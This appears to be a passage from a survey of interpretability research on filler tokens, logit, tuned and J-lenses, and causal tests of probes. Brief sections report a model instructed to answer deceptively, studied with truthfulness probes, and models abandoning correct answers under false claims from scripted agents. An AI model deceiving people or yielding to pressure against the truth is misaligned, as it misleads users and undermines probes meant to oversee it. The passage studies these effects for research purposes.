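
With 1,000 problems, a change of less than about 4 points may be due to chance. This threshold is lower when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, because the sampling error is smaller. Only the two Claude models and Gemini clearly improved on nested arithmetic.

For the other three models, the researchers couldn't prevent written reasoning, so they discarded the responses that contained it. This can badly distort the result. Claude Opus 4.6's arithmetic score appears to rise from 61.7% to 91.7%, but about 90% of its responses contained written reasoning, and the remaining ones probably came from easier problems. The researchers could use both procedures on Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 67.4% when they discarded the responses with reasoning and 57–58% when they prevented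 the reasoning.

The choice of filler mattered more than the choice of model. On multiplication, Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% with ten worked examples and no filler. The table shows how adding 100 tokens of each filler changed that score.

| Filler | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Ellipses | +1.4 |
| Digits of pi | +1.2 |
| Count | −1.4 |
| Square numbers | −9.8 |
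| Random numbers | −16.0 |
| Alphabet | −16.3 |
| The word "pause" | −78.9 |
| Lorem ipsum | −89.9 |
| Colours | −90.4 |
| Animals | −90.6 |

A list of animals lowered accuracy to zero because it led to the long outputs mentioned earlier. In a mixture of animals and Fibonacci numbers, 25% animals was enough to make responses so long that the server timed out. Accuracy therefore collapsed because the model wrote a different kind of text, as the input-distribution explanation predicts. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could mistake this change for a loss of the ability to multiply.

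The size of the collapse may also depend on the software. Baherwani and colleagues ran this sweep on their own server. On a commercial service, the same model scored 99.3% on the same problems without filler, and adding a count as filler made almost no difference.

Qwen3-235B counted the variables in short programs more accurately with any of the 17 fillers than with none. Lists of animals gave a large gain, and Fibonacci numbers gave a small one. To find where this difference arises, Baherwani and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the Fibonacci numbers with those from a list of animals, one layer at a time. Replacing them at any layer up to 30 of 94 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, but doing so from layer 70 on recovered none of it.

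The paper concludes that the benefit arises in early layers. But swapping the states at the very start of the network is almost the same as changing the filler words, so high recovery is expected there. The drop in recovery in later layers is more informative, because it suggests that the relevant information from the filler had already reached the answer position by layer 70.

The order of the filler mattered too. Fifty tokens of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the gain, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. Both sequences contain the same 100 tokens, so the number of extra positions can't explain the difference.

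### Multiple-choice questions

Jang and colleagues tested smaller models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and ARC consists of 1,172 science questions. The prompts contained no worked examples. As filler, they inserted a single character, such as a space, line break, full stop or dash, repeated 16 to 8,192 times, before "Answer:". The table compares results for prompts with no filler and prompts with 256 spaces.

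| Model | MMLU, no filler | MMLU, 256 spaces | ARC, no filler | ARC, 256 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 40.6% | 43.7% | 42.7% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0% | 57.8% | 74.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 67.1% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 78.7% | 77.6% | 92.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.5% | 82.6% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The largest gain with any character was 12.4 points, for SmolLM2. Jang and colleagues argue that small models benefit most because the extra positions make up for their limited capacity. Gemma, the second smallest model, does not fit this pattern. The larger models also had less room to improve, at least on ARC, where Qwen 2.5 32B already answered 95% of the questions correctly.

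SmolLM2's gain may instead come from a change in its preference for certain answer letters. Jang and colleagues compared only these letters' probabilities and took the highest as the model's choice. If a weak model prefers "A" regardless of the question, filler that reduces this preference will raise its accuracy without adding any reasoning. Seleznyov and colleagues had found that format changes often shift such preferences and that a simple correction can remove much of the effect. Applying that correction with and without filler would show whether SmolLM2's gain remains. Jang and colleagues did not run this test, and they did not try scrambled filler or blocked attention.

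On one question that Gemma answered correctly only with filler, some attention heads at the filler positions attended strongly to words in the question and, around layer 23 of 34, to the correct option. One example can't show that this attention caused the right answer.

Very long filler sharply reduced the models' accuracy. With 4,096 spaces, Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.5% on MMLU and Qwen 2.5 32B scored 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 78.2% with 2,048 spaces but only 48.7% with 4,096. The experiment can't distinguish between two possible causes: the question was thousands of tokens away from the answer slot, and such long runs of spaces are probably rare in training data.

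Jang and colleagues also tested the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at checkpoints throughout its training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks lowered its accuracy on ARC. This drop disappeared late in pretraining, and during instruction tuning the model scored about one point higher with the line breaks than without them. That gain is smaller than the standard error of a single test on 1,172 questions, but it appeared at checkpoint after checkpoint.

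### Why the results differ

With a count as the filler, Kimi K2.5 gained about 15 points on the equations of Brauer and colleagues but nothing on the nested arithmetic of Baherwani and colleagues. The theory offers a possible reason. Nested arithmetic is mostly a chain of dependent steps, and extra positions don't lengthen the chain that a model can complete. The equations also contain a chain, but the model first has to find the relevant definitions among irrelevant ones, and it can do that search in parallel. However, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on the same nested arithmetic, so the structure of the task can't be the whole explanation.

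**Starting accuracy.** Filler has little room to help a model that already fails or solves almost every problem. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that it helps only above a minimum level of ability. That level can't be the same for every task, since filler doubled Kimi K2's accuracy on the equations from 18.4% but didn't improve DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy of 34.5% on arithmetic.

Filler tokens did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 in 2023 tests, but they do help several later models. Training or size may explain the difference, but the tests also changed. The early tests used common benchmarks, while most of the later gains come from artificial tasks whose steps researchers can control.

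A counting sequence was the best filler for Claude Opus 4.5 on multiplication, but it did not help Qwen3-235B with the same number of worked examples. Some other fillers did help Qwen3-235B. A study that tries only one filler can miss an effect, while one that tries many and reports only the best will exaggerate it.

**Worked examples.** On multiplication with 100 filler tokens, the effects of the 17 fillers on Qwen3-235B had a standard deviation of 5.2 points without examples in the prompt and 1.2 points with ten. The ranking also reversed, with the fillers that did the most harm without examples tending to help most with them. Examples show the model that a short answer follows the filler, which may prevent some of the harm from an unfamiliar sequence. Examples don't always protect the model, since Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy collapsed even with ten.

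## What intermediate layers predict when the answer moves later

Suppose a prompt reads "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", followed by ten dots and "Answer:". The model should predict 80 after "Answer:", but at the first dot the correct next token is another dot. If a lens shows 74, tungsten's atomic number, at that dot, the reading can't be an ordinary next-token prediction. Its meaning depends on how the lens turns a hidden state into words, and the logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens (J-lens) make different assumptions about where a word will appear.

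### The tuned lens and the next token

Belrose and colleagues describe two problems with the logit lens. First, it leaves out the later layers' additions, which may be far from zero on average, so the vector lacks something the output step normally receives. Second, layers represent the same content differently, so a direction that stands for " Paris" at the last layer may stand for something else at layer 10.

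The tuned lens addresses both problems with a learned map for each layer ℓ:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average missing addition, and the matrix A_ℓ translates from the layer's own way of representing content to that of the last layer. Training starts from the logit lens, with A_ℓ as the identity matrix and b_ℓ at zero. It then adjusts both to minimise, on average over ordinary text,

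KL(p_final ‖ tuned lens(h))

where p_final is the model's own final prediction at the same position. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the correct answer, the lens has no incentive to learn facts that the model itself lacks.

The map also reduces the bias of the logit lens, which systematically gives some vocabulary items too much probability. If a lens gives a token 8% on average over a corpus and the final layer gives it 1%, finding that token near the top of one reading means little. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. If the filler is dots, such a lens would show a dot at every filler position, and a researcher couldn't tell whether it reflected the input or a prediction that another dot comes next. The tuned lens had much lower bias and perplexity than the logit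 lens in all the model families tested.

Researchers also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state that most influenced the lens, removed them, and let the model continue. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too.

For filler, however, the tuned lens's training objective is a drawback. The lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which at a filler dot is usually another dot. A lens that matched that prediction perfectly would show only the dot, even if the hidden state contained 74, tungsten's atomic number.

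### The J-lens and later tokens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the J-lens to find words that a model is ready to use at some point, now or later. Take the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and nudge it slightly. The nudge changes the final-layer vector at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. A Jacobian matrix records how fast each number in a final vector changes with each number in the nudged one. The J-lens averages these matrices:

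J_ℓ = E_(t, t′ ≥ t, prompt) [ ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) ]

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The average runs over source positions t, target positions t′ and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix a model's general tendency to output a word with how that prompt uses the word. Averaging is meant to isolate the general tendency. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the formula would give the logit lens.

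The J-lens can show words that never appear in the output. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" during the count, although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. The readings were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network, and they switched to the next token in the last few layers.

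Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain what the averaged matrix approximates. Let f(h) be the average final-layer vector at the current and later positions. The best linear guess at f(h), in the least-squares sense, has the slope

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If the hidden states follow a normal distribution, the least-squares slope equals the average Jacobian. For other distributions, the two can differ. Suppose h is a single number and f(h) = h³. If h follows a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 but the least-squares slope is 0.6.

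Even the best linear approximation misses any curvature in f. Yan and colleagues found that on Qwen3-8B, both kinds of error shrink in layers closer to the output, which may explain why J-lens readings from early layers are noisy.

Yan and colleagues found that a small minority of source-target pairs have most of the effect, even though the formula seems to give later positions most of the weight. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of a source and a target at the same or a later position, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them. The pairs with most of the effect are mainly those at the same or neighbouring positions, along with pairs that include one of a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others.

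They then built versions of the lens from selected pairs and tested them on six tasks, such as answering questions that link two facts. The concept score counts the combinations of layer and position where a needed intermediate concept is among the lens's top ten tokens. The next-token score counts the consecutive layers, going back from the last, where the lens's top token is the true next token.

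| Pairs used | Concept score | Next-token score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 | 0.63 |

A lens built only from same-position effects found nearly as many concepts as the full lens, and one built only from later positions found about four-fifths as many. The two lenses must therefore pick up much of the same information. Yan and colleagues tested one model, fitted each lens on 200 examples, and describe the work as unfinished.

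| Lens | What it does to the hidden state | Assumption about where the word appears |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing before the final normalisation | Reads the hidden state as if it were the last layer's |
| Tuned lens | Applies a map fitted to the model's final predictions | As the next token at this position |
| J-lens | Multiplies by an average effect on final states | Here or later, with no particular place specified |

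### Writing with a lens direction

The logit lens and the J-lens also differ when researchers use them to edit a hidden state. Each lens gives a direction for every word. The logit lens uses the word's row in the output matrix, while the J-lens multiplies that row by J_ℓ to get the change at layer ℓ that should raise the word's score most.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared logit lens and J-lens directions in Gemma-3-4B-it, a model with 34 layers. Their prompts gave five examples of countries and their capitals, then ended with a question such as "Q: France" and "A:". In one kind of edit, they added the direction for a different capital, such as "Tokyo", to the hidden state at the last token. Adding the logit lens direction made that capital the model's top prediction for at least 90% of items from layer 7 onward. The J-lens direction reached that level only at layer 28.

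The other edit replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "Japan" at the earlier country token, without editing the last token. At layer 20, the J-lens direction changed the answer to the new country's capital in 73% of pairs, compared with 2% for the logit lens direction. The logit lens direction was therefore better for changing a token's immediate output, while the J-lens direction was better for changing the information that later tokens use.

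The J-lens direction did not work for every kind of word. For antonyms and French translations, neither direction succeeded in more than 7% of pairs, although copying the whole hidden state from another prompt succeeded in at least 80%. The hidden state therefore contained the word, but the J-lens direction did not capture it. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging removes the effects of a word with many senses because those effects differ between contexts. Country names have more consistent effects.

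### Two numbers and their sum

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position while DeepSeek V3 added the atomic numbers of two elements. They counted how often the highest-ranked number was the first value, the second value or the sum. Because they ignored all tokens except numbers, a match doesn't mean that the model was about to output that number, as a dot may have been far more likely.

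When the filler was ten dots and the final answer was correct, the first value was clearest at the start of the filler and the second was clearest further along. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. For the atomic numbers of tungsten plus carbon, the order would be 74, then 6, then 80. Kimi K2 showed the same general pattern, as did DeepSeek V3 when the filler was a count or 50 dots.

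Without filler, the researchers could read the intermediate layers only at the end of the question and at the answer slot. At the answer slot, the sum was clearer than the two addends, which were not separated by position. This fits the idea that the model normally does the calculation in one place but can spread it over more positions when filler is available.

Looking for 74 requires knowing that 74 is correct. To see what an outsider could recover, Brauer and colleagues combined the readings for each question into one ranked list:

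1. At each layer and filler position, take the probability of every token under the logit lens.
2. Subtract that token's average probability at the same place over all questions, which removes tokens that appear regardless of the elements.
3. Add up the differences over all filler positions and the second half of the layers, then rank the tokens.

In one example, the two elements appear to be neptunium and boron, with atomic numbers 93 and 5. The list began with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", and "5" came two places after "93". The filler positions evidently held the names of elements as well as their numbers.

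Step 2 can also remove useful information. When the filler is a count, digits are common in every reading, so subtracting the average can suppress a digit that the model also needs for its calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to name the two values from the top 50 tokens. When the filler was a count to ten, it found both within ten guesses 79.1% of the time with the subtraction and 90.6% of the time without it.

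### The missing sum in wrong answers

The same lists suggest where a calculation fails. The table shows how often the two highest-ranked numbers after ten dots were the two addends or included the sum.

| Model and outcome | Both addends | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, correct | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong | 55.4% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2, correct | 72.4% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2, wrong | 81.8% | 0.7% |

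Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models usually retrieved both facts and then failed to add them. When the models answered incorrectly, the addends were easier to find because the sum no longer took one of the top two places.

Finding the addends is better evidence that the model didn't add the numbers than failing to find the sum. At the end of the network, any lens must agree with the model's output, so if the model answers 81 when the correct sum is 80, 80 can't be the top number at the answer slot. Searching for the correct sum also doesn't distinguish a model that never added the numbers from one that added them wrongly.

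Questions about the last letter of a capital gave a different result. The capital's name was among the top two words less often when the answer was wrong (47.9% of the time for DeepSeek V3 and 41.6% for Kimi K2) than when it was correct (58.3% and 57.5%). Some of these errors therefore probably began with a failure to retrieve the capital.

### The steps of an equation

Brauer and colleagues also compared readings of DeepSeek V3 on the equation problems under three conditions, with 500 examples per condition. In the example given earlier, the model starts from 51 and has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164.

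Without filler, the values appeared at the answer slot, with the operands in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over the filler positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

This matches the theoretical limit described earlier, that filler adds width but no depth. However, Brauer and colleagues based the comparison on how averaged heatmaps look for one task, and they do not claim that it proves the model uses different algorithms.

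The readings showed some steps more clearly than others. The table shows how often each value was among the highest-ranked numbers in the combined list, across 1,824 correct answers with dots or a count as filler.

| Step | In the example | In the top two | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 51 | 2% | 51% |
| First product | 102 | 11% | 64% |
| Queried variable | 81 | 82% | 97% |
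| Second product | 243 | 61% | 93% |
| Answer | 164 | 22% | 80% |

The starting value was already in the prompt, so the model may not have needed to store another copy. When the queried variable was not ranked first, the second product, a neighbouring step in the same calculation, was first in 67% of cases. As a control, the researchers scored each problem against the list from a different problem. The queried variable was then among the top five numbers only 1.3% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the matching list.

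### Transplanting only the positions with a reading

A lens can decode a number that the model never uses. Swapping the stored keys and values of the whole filler region had already shown that the answer depends on something there, but it had not shown whether the answer depends on the positions where a lens decodes a number.

Brauer and colleagues tested this on two-element sums with 50 dots, which gave 53 positions in the filler region. They selected a position for an addend if that addend was the top number at one or more layers in over 15% of correct examples. The rule gave 12 positions for the first addend and 16 for the second, and a position could be selected for both.

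They then paired questions that shared one element. The target might ask for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, which is 80, and the donor for the sum for copper and carbon, which is 35. Because both include carbon, any move toward 35 must come from the first element. The table shows how many places the donor's answer rose in the model's ranking of next tokens, and how often it became the top prediction.

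| Addend that differs | Positions transplanted | Places gained | Donor's answer on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 with a reading | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | 41 others | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 with a reading | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | 37 others | 12 | 0.2% |

The 12 positions recovered 93% of the full effect for the first addend, and the 16 positions recovered 85% for the second. The number of positions can't explain this, since the 41 others recovered much less. The two groups' gains don't have to add up to the total, because the effect of a transplant is not linear.

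The lens therefore identified the right positions, but the experiment didn't test whether it decoded their content correctly. As with the whole-region transplant, either the number 29 or a stored name ("copper") could have raised the donor's answer. Replacing only the direction for 29, as Zahedi and colleagues did for country names, would test whether the number has this effect.

### Words that are readable but unused

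Zahedi and colleagues found a case where the position of a J-lens reading was misleading. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-3-4B-it has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The J-lens ranked "Texas" highly at the Dallas tokens from layer 6. At the last token, it read "Texas" at layer 25, followed by "Austin". This looks as if the model both identified the state and used it to find the capital at the last token.

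In questions of this type, an edit that replaced the state or country at the city token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. The model did not use that information at the last token, even though the lens could decode it there.

Such edits also work only up to a certain layer. In the country experiment, copying the hidden state for "Japan" over the one for "Russia" changed the answer from Moscow to Tokyo up to layer 21. From layer 22 it had no effect, because later tokens had already received the information. Likewise, a number that is clearest at a late layer of a filler position may be left over from use at an earlier layer. The transplants by Brauer and colleagues replaced every layer at once, so they can't show which layers the answer slot read from.

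Written reasoning, like filler dots, moves an answer to a later position. When Zahedi and colleagues prompted Gemma to reason step by step, the correct answer was often the top word in some hidden state before the model wrote any reasoning. This happened for 89–92% of questions that needed one retrieved fact and 39–63% of those that needed several steps, compared with at most 5% for wrong alternatives. In ordering puzzles, however, the answer appeared only as the model wrote its final reasoning steps.

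### Agreement between lenses

Brauer and colleagues tested whether filler readings depend on the choice of lens by fitting a J-lens to DeepSeek V3 and comparing it with the logit lens on 244 correctly answered sums. If the readings did depend on the lens, they would reflect the lens more than the model. For each value, the table gives the layer and position where that value was most often the top number.

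| Value | Best place | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First addend | "Filler:" label, layer 50 | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Second addend | A filler dot, layer 51 | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | Answer slot, layer 59 | 88.5% | 88.1% |

For each of the three values, both lenses gave the same place, and their results differed by at most 2 points, or about five questions. The J-lens did not find the values earlier or more reliably. But these places are all near the end of DeepSeek V3's 61 layers, where the two lenses should differ least. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the two lenses' directions for the same word had an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8, rising to 0.79 at layer 33. The agreement on DeepSeek V3 therefore supports the late readings but doesn't validate either lens in early layers.

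The best position for the first addend was the label before the dots, so the model had apparently retrieved that number before the filler began.

Most of the analysis used a copy of DeepSeek V3 compressed to 4 bits per weight. When the researchers repeated it with the original 8-bit model, the first addend and the sum peaked at the same positions, but the second addend peaked four positions later, a large shift in a row of ten dots. Compression barely changed how often both addends were among the top ten numbers (63.1% of examples with 4 bits and 63.6% with 8). The results therefore support the claim that the model stores the second number somewhere in the filler more strongly than the claim that the number is stored at a particular dot.

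### Where the evidence stands and when the prediction settles

The position of the evidence can also affect how many layers a model needs to reach an answer. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) applied the logit lens to GPT-2, using questions about a set of documents in which only one was relevant. As in the earlier *lost in the middle* experiments, the tests placed that document at the beginning, middle or end.

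For each question, Kongmanee recorded the first layer at which the correct answer was the top token and the layer at which it became the final choice. The gap between the two was smaller on average when the relevant document came first or last. With the document in the middle of a long prompt, the correct token first appeared at a similar depth but took many more layers to become the final choice. The gap formed a rough inverted U when plotted against the document's position, while accuracy formed the usual U. The averages come from ten runs.

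Kongmanee concludes that the model needs more refinement when the evidence is in the middle, but the experiment does not rule out an effect of the logit lens. GPT-2 uses absolute position embeddings, so moving a document changes the embeddings added to its tokens as well as the text around it. Either change could affect what the lens shows at a middle layer without affecting how the model reaches its answer. Accuracy also varied with position, so the questions answered correctly may have differed between the middle and end placements. Testing the same questions at every position with a second lens would help separate these effects.

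### Disputes over the J-lens

An informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium compared how highly the logit lens and the J-lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and the two were practically tied at the remaining layer. The J-lens also did worse on the tokens one to five places later, where averaging over later positions should have helped it. This weakens the reply that the J-lens did worse because it was not designed to recover the next token.

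Sample size doesn't seem to explain the failure. The replication fitted its lens to 30 texts and then to 150, with much the same result, while Brauer and colleagues used 100 for DeepSeek V3. The choice of model may matter more, since Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other models. Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens reads visible answers a layer or two earlier than the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B-it. They looked for answers to questions, while the replication looked for the next token in general text, so both results can be right.

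A lens can score well on such tests by always ranking commas and other frequent tokens highly. GPT-2's final step adds a constant term that favours common tokens, and both lenses include it. Removing the term greatly changed the ranks that both lenses gave to tokens, but not which lens did better. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the Jacobian matrix, the J-lens seemed to do better at seven of the 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens for 60 prompts, all of them generic ones such as commas. One safeguard is to subtract each token's average score over many questions, as Brauer and colleagues did with the logit lens.

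The original J-lens formula measures effects on the final layer, where the model is preparing its next token. Brauer has argued separately that the final layer shouldn't be the default target. In DeepSeek V3, a J-lens with this target raises the scores of all number tokens together through the first two-thirds of the network. A researcher who counts any number among the top tokens as a sign of arithmetic would then find arithmetic almost everywhere. Brauer and colleagues still used the final layer in their comparison, because raising all numbers equally can't change which number ranks first.

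**Noise in early layers.** Early hidden states might contain few words to read, or the J-lens might fail to read them. The *R-lens* is a variant built to test the second possibility. It keeps the average but calculates the effect of a nudge differently. Normalisation, for example, divides a vector by its size, so a nudge that only lengthens the vector doesn't change the result, and an ordinary Jacobian assigns that direction an effect of zero. The R-lens treats the size as a constant, so the direction still counts. When a layer multiplies two branches, the R-lens also divides credit between them instead of counting both in full.

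In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only from layer 14. The R-lens's developers found no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest models they tested, but the advantage grew with model size. An early "Japan" could be just an association with sushi that plays no part in the answer. To check this, they removed each lens's direction for the intermediate word on 30 questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. This suggests that at least some early hidden states contain usable words, and that part of the noise comes from the J-lens itself.

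## Testing a readout with neutral edits

When a doubled space changes what a probe or lens shows, the readout may have failed while the model's prediction stayed the same. Or the prediction may have changed, and the readout may have shown this correctly. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to record both the readout and the model's final prediction before and after the edit.

Neutral edits often change predictions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that rewording multiple-choice science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and a good readout of the model's answer should have changed each time.

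### Four outcomes for each prompt

For a readout that is supposed to show the model's final answer, each edited prompt has one of four outcomes.

| | Readout stays the same | Readout changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction stays the same** | Correct: nothing to report | False change: the readout is fragile |
| **Prediction changes** | Missed change: the readout doesn't depend on what changed the answer | Tracking, if the readout moves to the new answer |

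In an invented example, the readout matches the model's answer on each of 1,000 true-or-false questions. An extra comma then changes the model's answer to 100 of them.

| Model's prediction | Prompts | Readout flips | Share that flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 900 | 90 | 10% (false-change rate) |
| Changed | 100 | 70 | 70% (tracking rate) |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 160 | 16% (overall flip rate) |

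The overall flip rate of 16% doesn't show the difference between the rates for changed and unchanged predictions. A readout that flipped at random on 16% of prompts would have the same overall rate, but its flips would carry no information about the model. It would flip on about 144 of the 900 unchanged predictions and 16 of the 100 changed ones. A perfect readout would flip on all 100 changed predictions and no others. A readout that never flipped would have the lowest overall rate but miss every change.

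Even with a false-change rate of 10%, more than half of the flips in the example are false (90 of 160), because unchanged predictions are much more common than changed ones. The tracking rate comes from only 100 prompts, so its 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the false-change rate.

If the readout had disagreed with the model before the edit, a flip in the readout could have made the two agree, but it would have been counted in the table as a false change. Researchers can avoid this by using only prompts on which the two agree beforehand, or by reporting the other prompts separately.

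Flips also depend on how close each score was to its threshold, so it helps to record the scores themselves. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the model's preference between two answers as a dot product. If z is the normalised vector after the last layer and u₊ and u₋ are the output-matrix rows for the two answers, the difference in log-probability is

ℓ = z · v, where v = u₊ − u₋

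An edit that moves z by Δz changes this difference by Δz · v, so the direction of the movement matters as well as its size. A linear probe has its own direction w, and its score changes by w · Δz. Suppose v = (1, 0), w = (0.8, 0.6) and the edit moves z by (0, −2). The model's preference doesn't change, but the probe's score falls by 1.2, which turns a score of 1 into −0.2 and flips the probe's prediction. At earlier layers, the effect on the model's preference also depends on the later computation, so comparing directions is less simple.

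### Intermediate values need a causal test

The four outcomes assume that the readout should match the prediction, but a readout of an intermediate value need not. Suppose a model adds the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and a row of dots changes its answer from 80 to 81. The model may still have retrieved the correct value for tungsten, 74. If so, a lens that continues to show 74 would be right, although it would be counted in the table as missing a change.

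Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, found such a case in questions that link two facts, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". The intermediate fact, Spain, never appears in the text. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted agents claimed that the answer was the capital of a different country, and the model sometimes changed its answer to match. The claims offer false evidence, so they are not a neutral edit, but they leave the correct answer unchanged. They also show what can happen to an intermediate value when the model's final answer changes.

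In three of four models, the Jacobian lens still showed the original country or other linking entity after the model had given in. Ni and Zou measured how often the entity was among the lens's top 100 tokens and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. The difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B-it, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Hiding Llama's own earlier answer raised its difference to 0.25.

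In exploratory tests, Ni and Zou added the J-lens direction for the original entity to the hidden state. This restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, even though the entity was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model. Researchers therefore can't tell whether an intermediate value affects the answer just by reading it. They have to change the value and see whether the answer changes.

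Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, recorded both the prediction and the readout during such an intervention. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to respond deceptively to factual statements and applied an existing truthfulness probe to its hidden states. To remove individual parts of a hidden state, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the state as a sum of a few learned directions called features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

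Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's score changed most when the probe-only features were removed, by a relative 0.24 compared with 0.05 for the shared features. An edit that mainly disturbed the probe-only features would therefore tend to produce false changes.

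The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Random features flipped only 1%, so the probe-only features also had some effect on the model's answers.

The same comparison can be used to test lenses. Belrose and colleagues tested whether a change in the hidden state shifts the lens's output and the model's output in the same direction, which they call *stimulus-response alignment*. They took the ten directions that most influenced the lens, replaced the hidden state's values along them with those from another text, and compared the two resulting shifts. In a small Pythia model, the shifts were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens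 than for the logit lens. Stimulus-response alignment is a graded version of the tracking rate that measures how closely the readout follows the model instead of counting flips.

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measured the smallest push that changes a model's answer. They found the word that the J-lens most often ranked first across the last ten layers, then pushed the hidden states toward or away from it with increasing force. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its correct answers after an average push of 15% of the hidden state's length, and its wrong answers after 5%. Across three models and five datasets, the size of the push separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.75. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer needs a larger push than a randomly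 chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. Some answers may resist a push in any direction, so comparing these results with random pushes of the same length would show how much they depend on the particular word.

The choice of direction affects what such a test can find. Zahedi and colleagues intervened successfully with logit lens directions at the last token, so these directions can be useful at least for changing a model's immediate output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is therefore too broad when it says that J-lens directions are useful for interventions but the logit lens and tuned lens largely lack this use. An intervention on a value that matters may still fail if the researcher uses the wrong direction or position.

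Replacing a model's internal states can also change its output even when probes recover little from those states. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the states at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but replacing the states there had no effect on the answer.

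A probe can find information that a model can't yet use in its answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a vector to the hidden states of one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the model's answers were no better than chance (11.1%), but a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time. Before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. Random weights can therefore carry a signal forward well enough for a probe to find it, so high probe accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned to use the information.

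### Truthfulness probes and the model's knowledge

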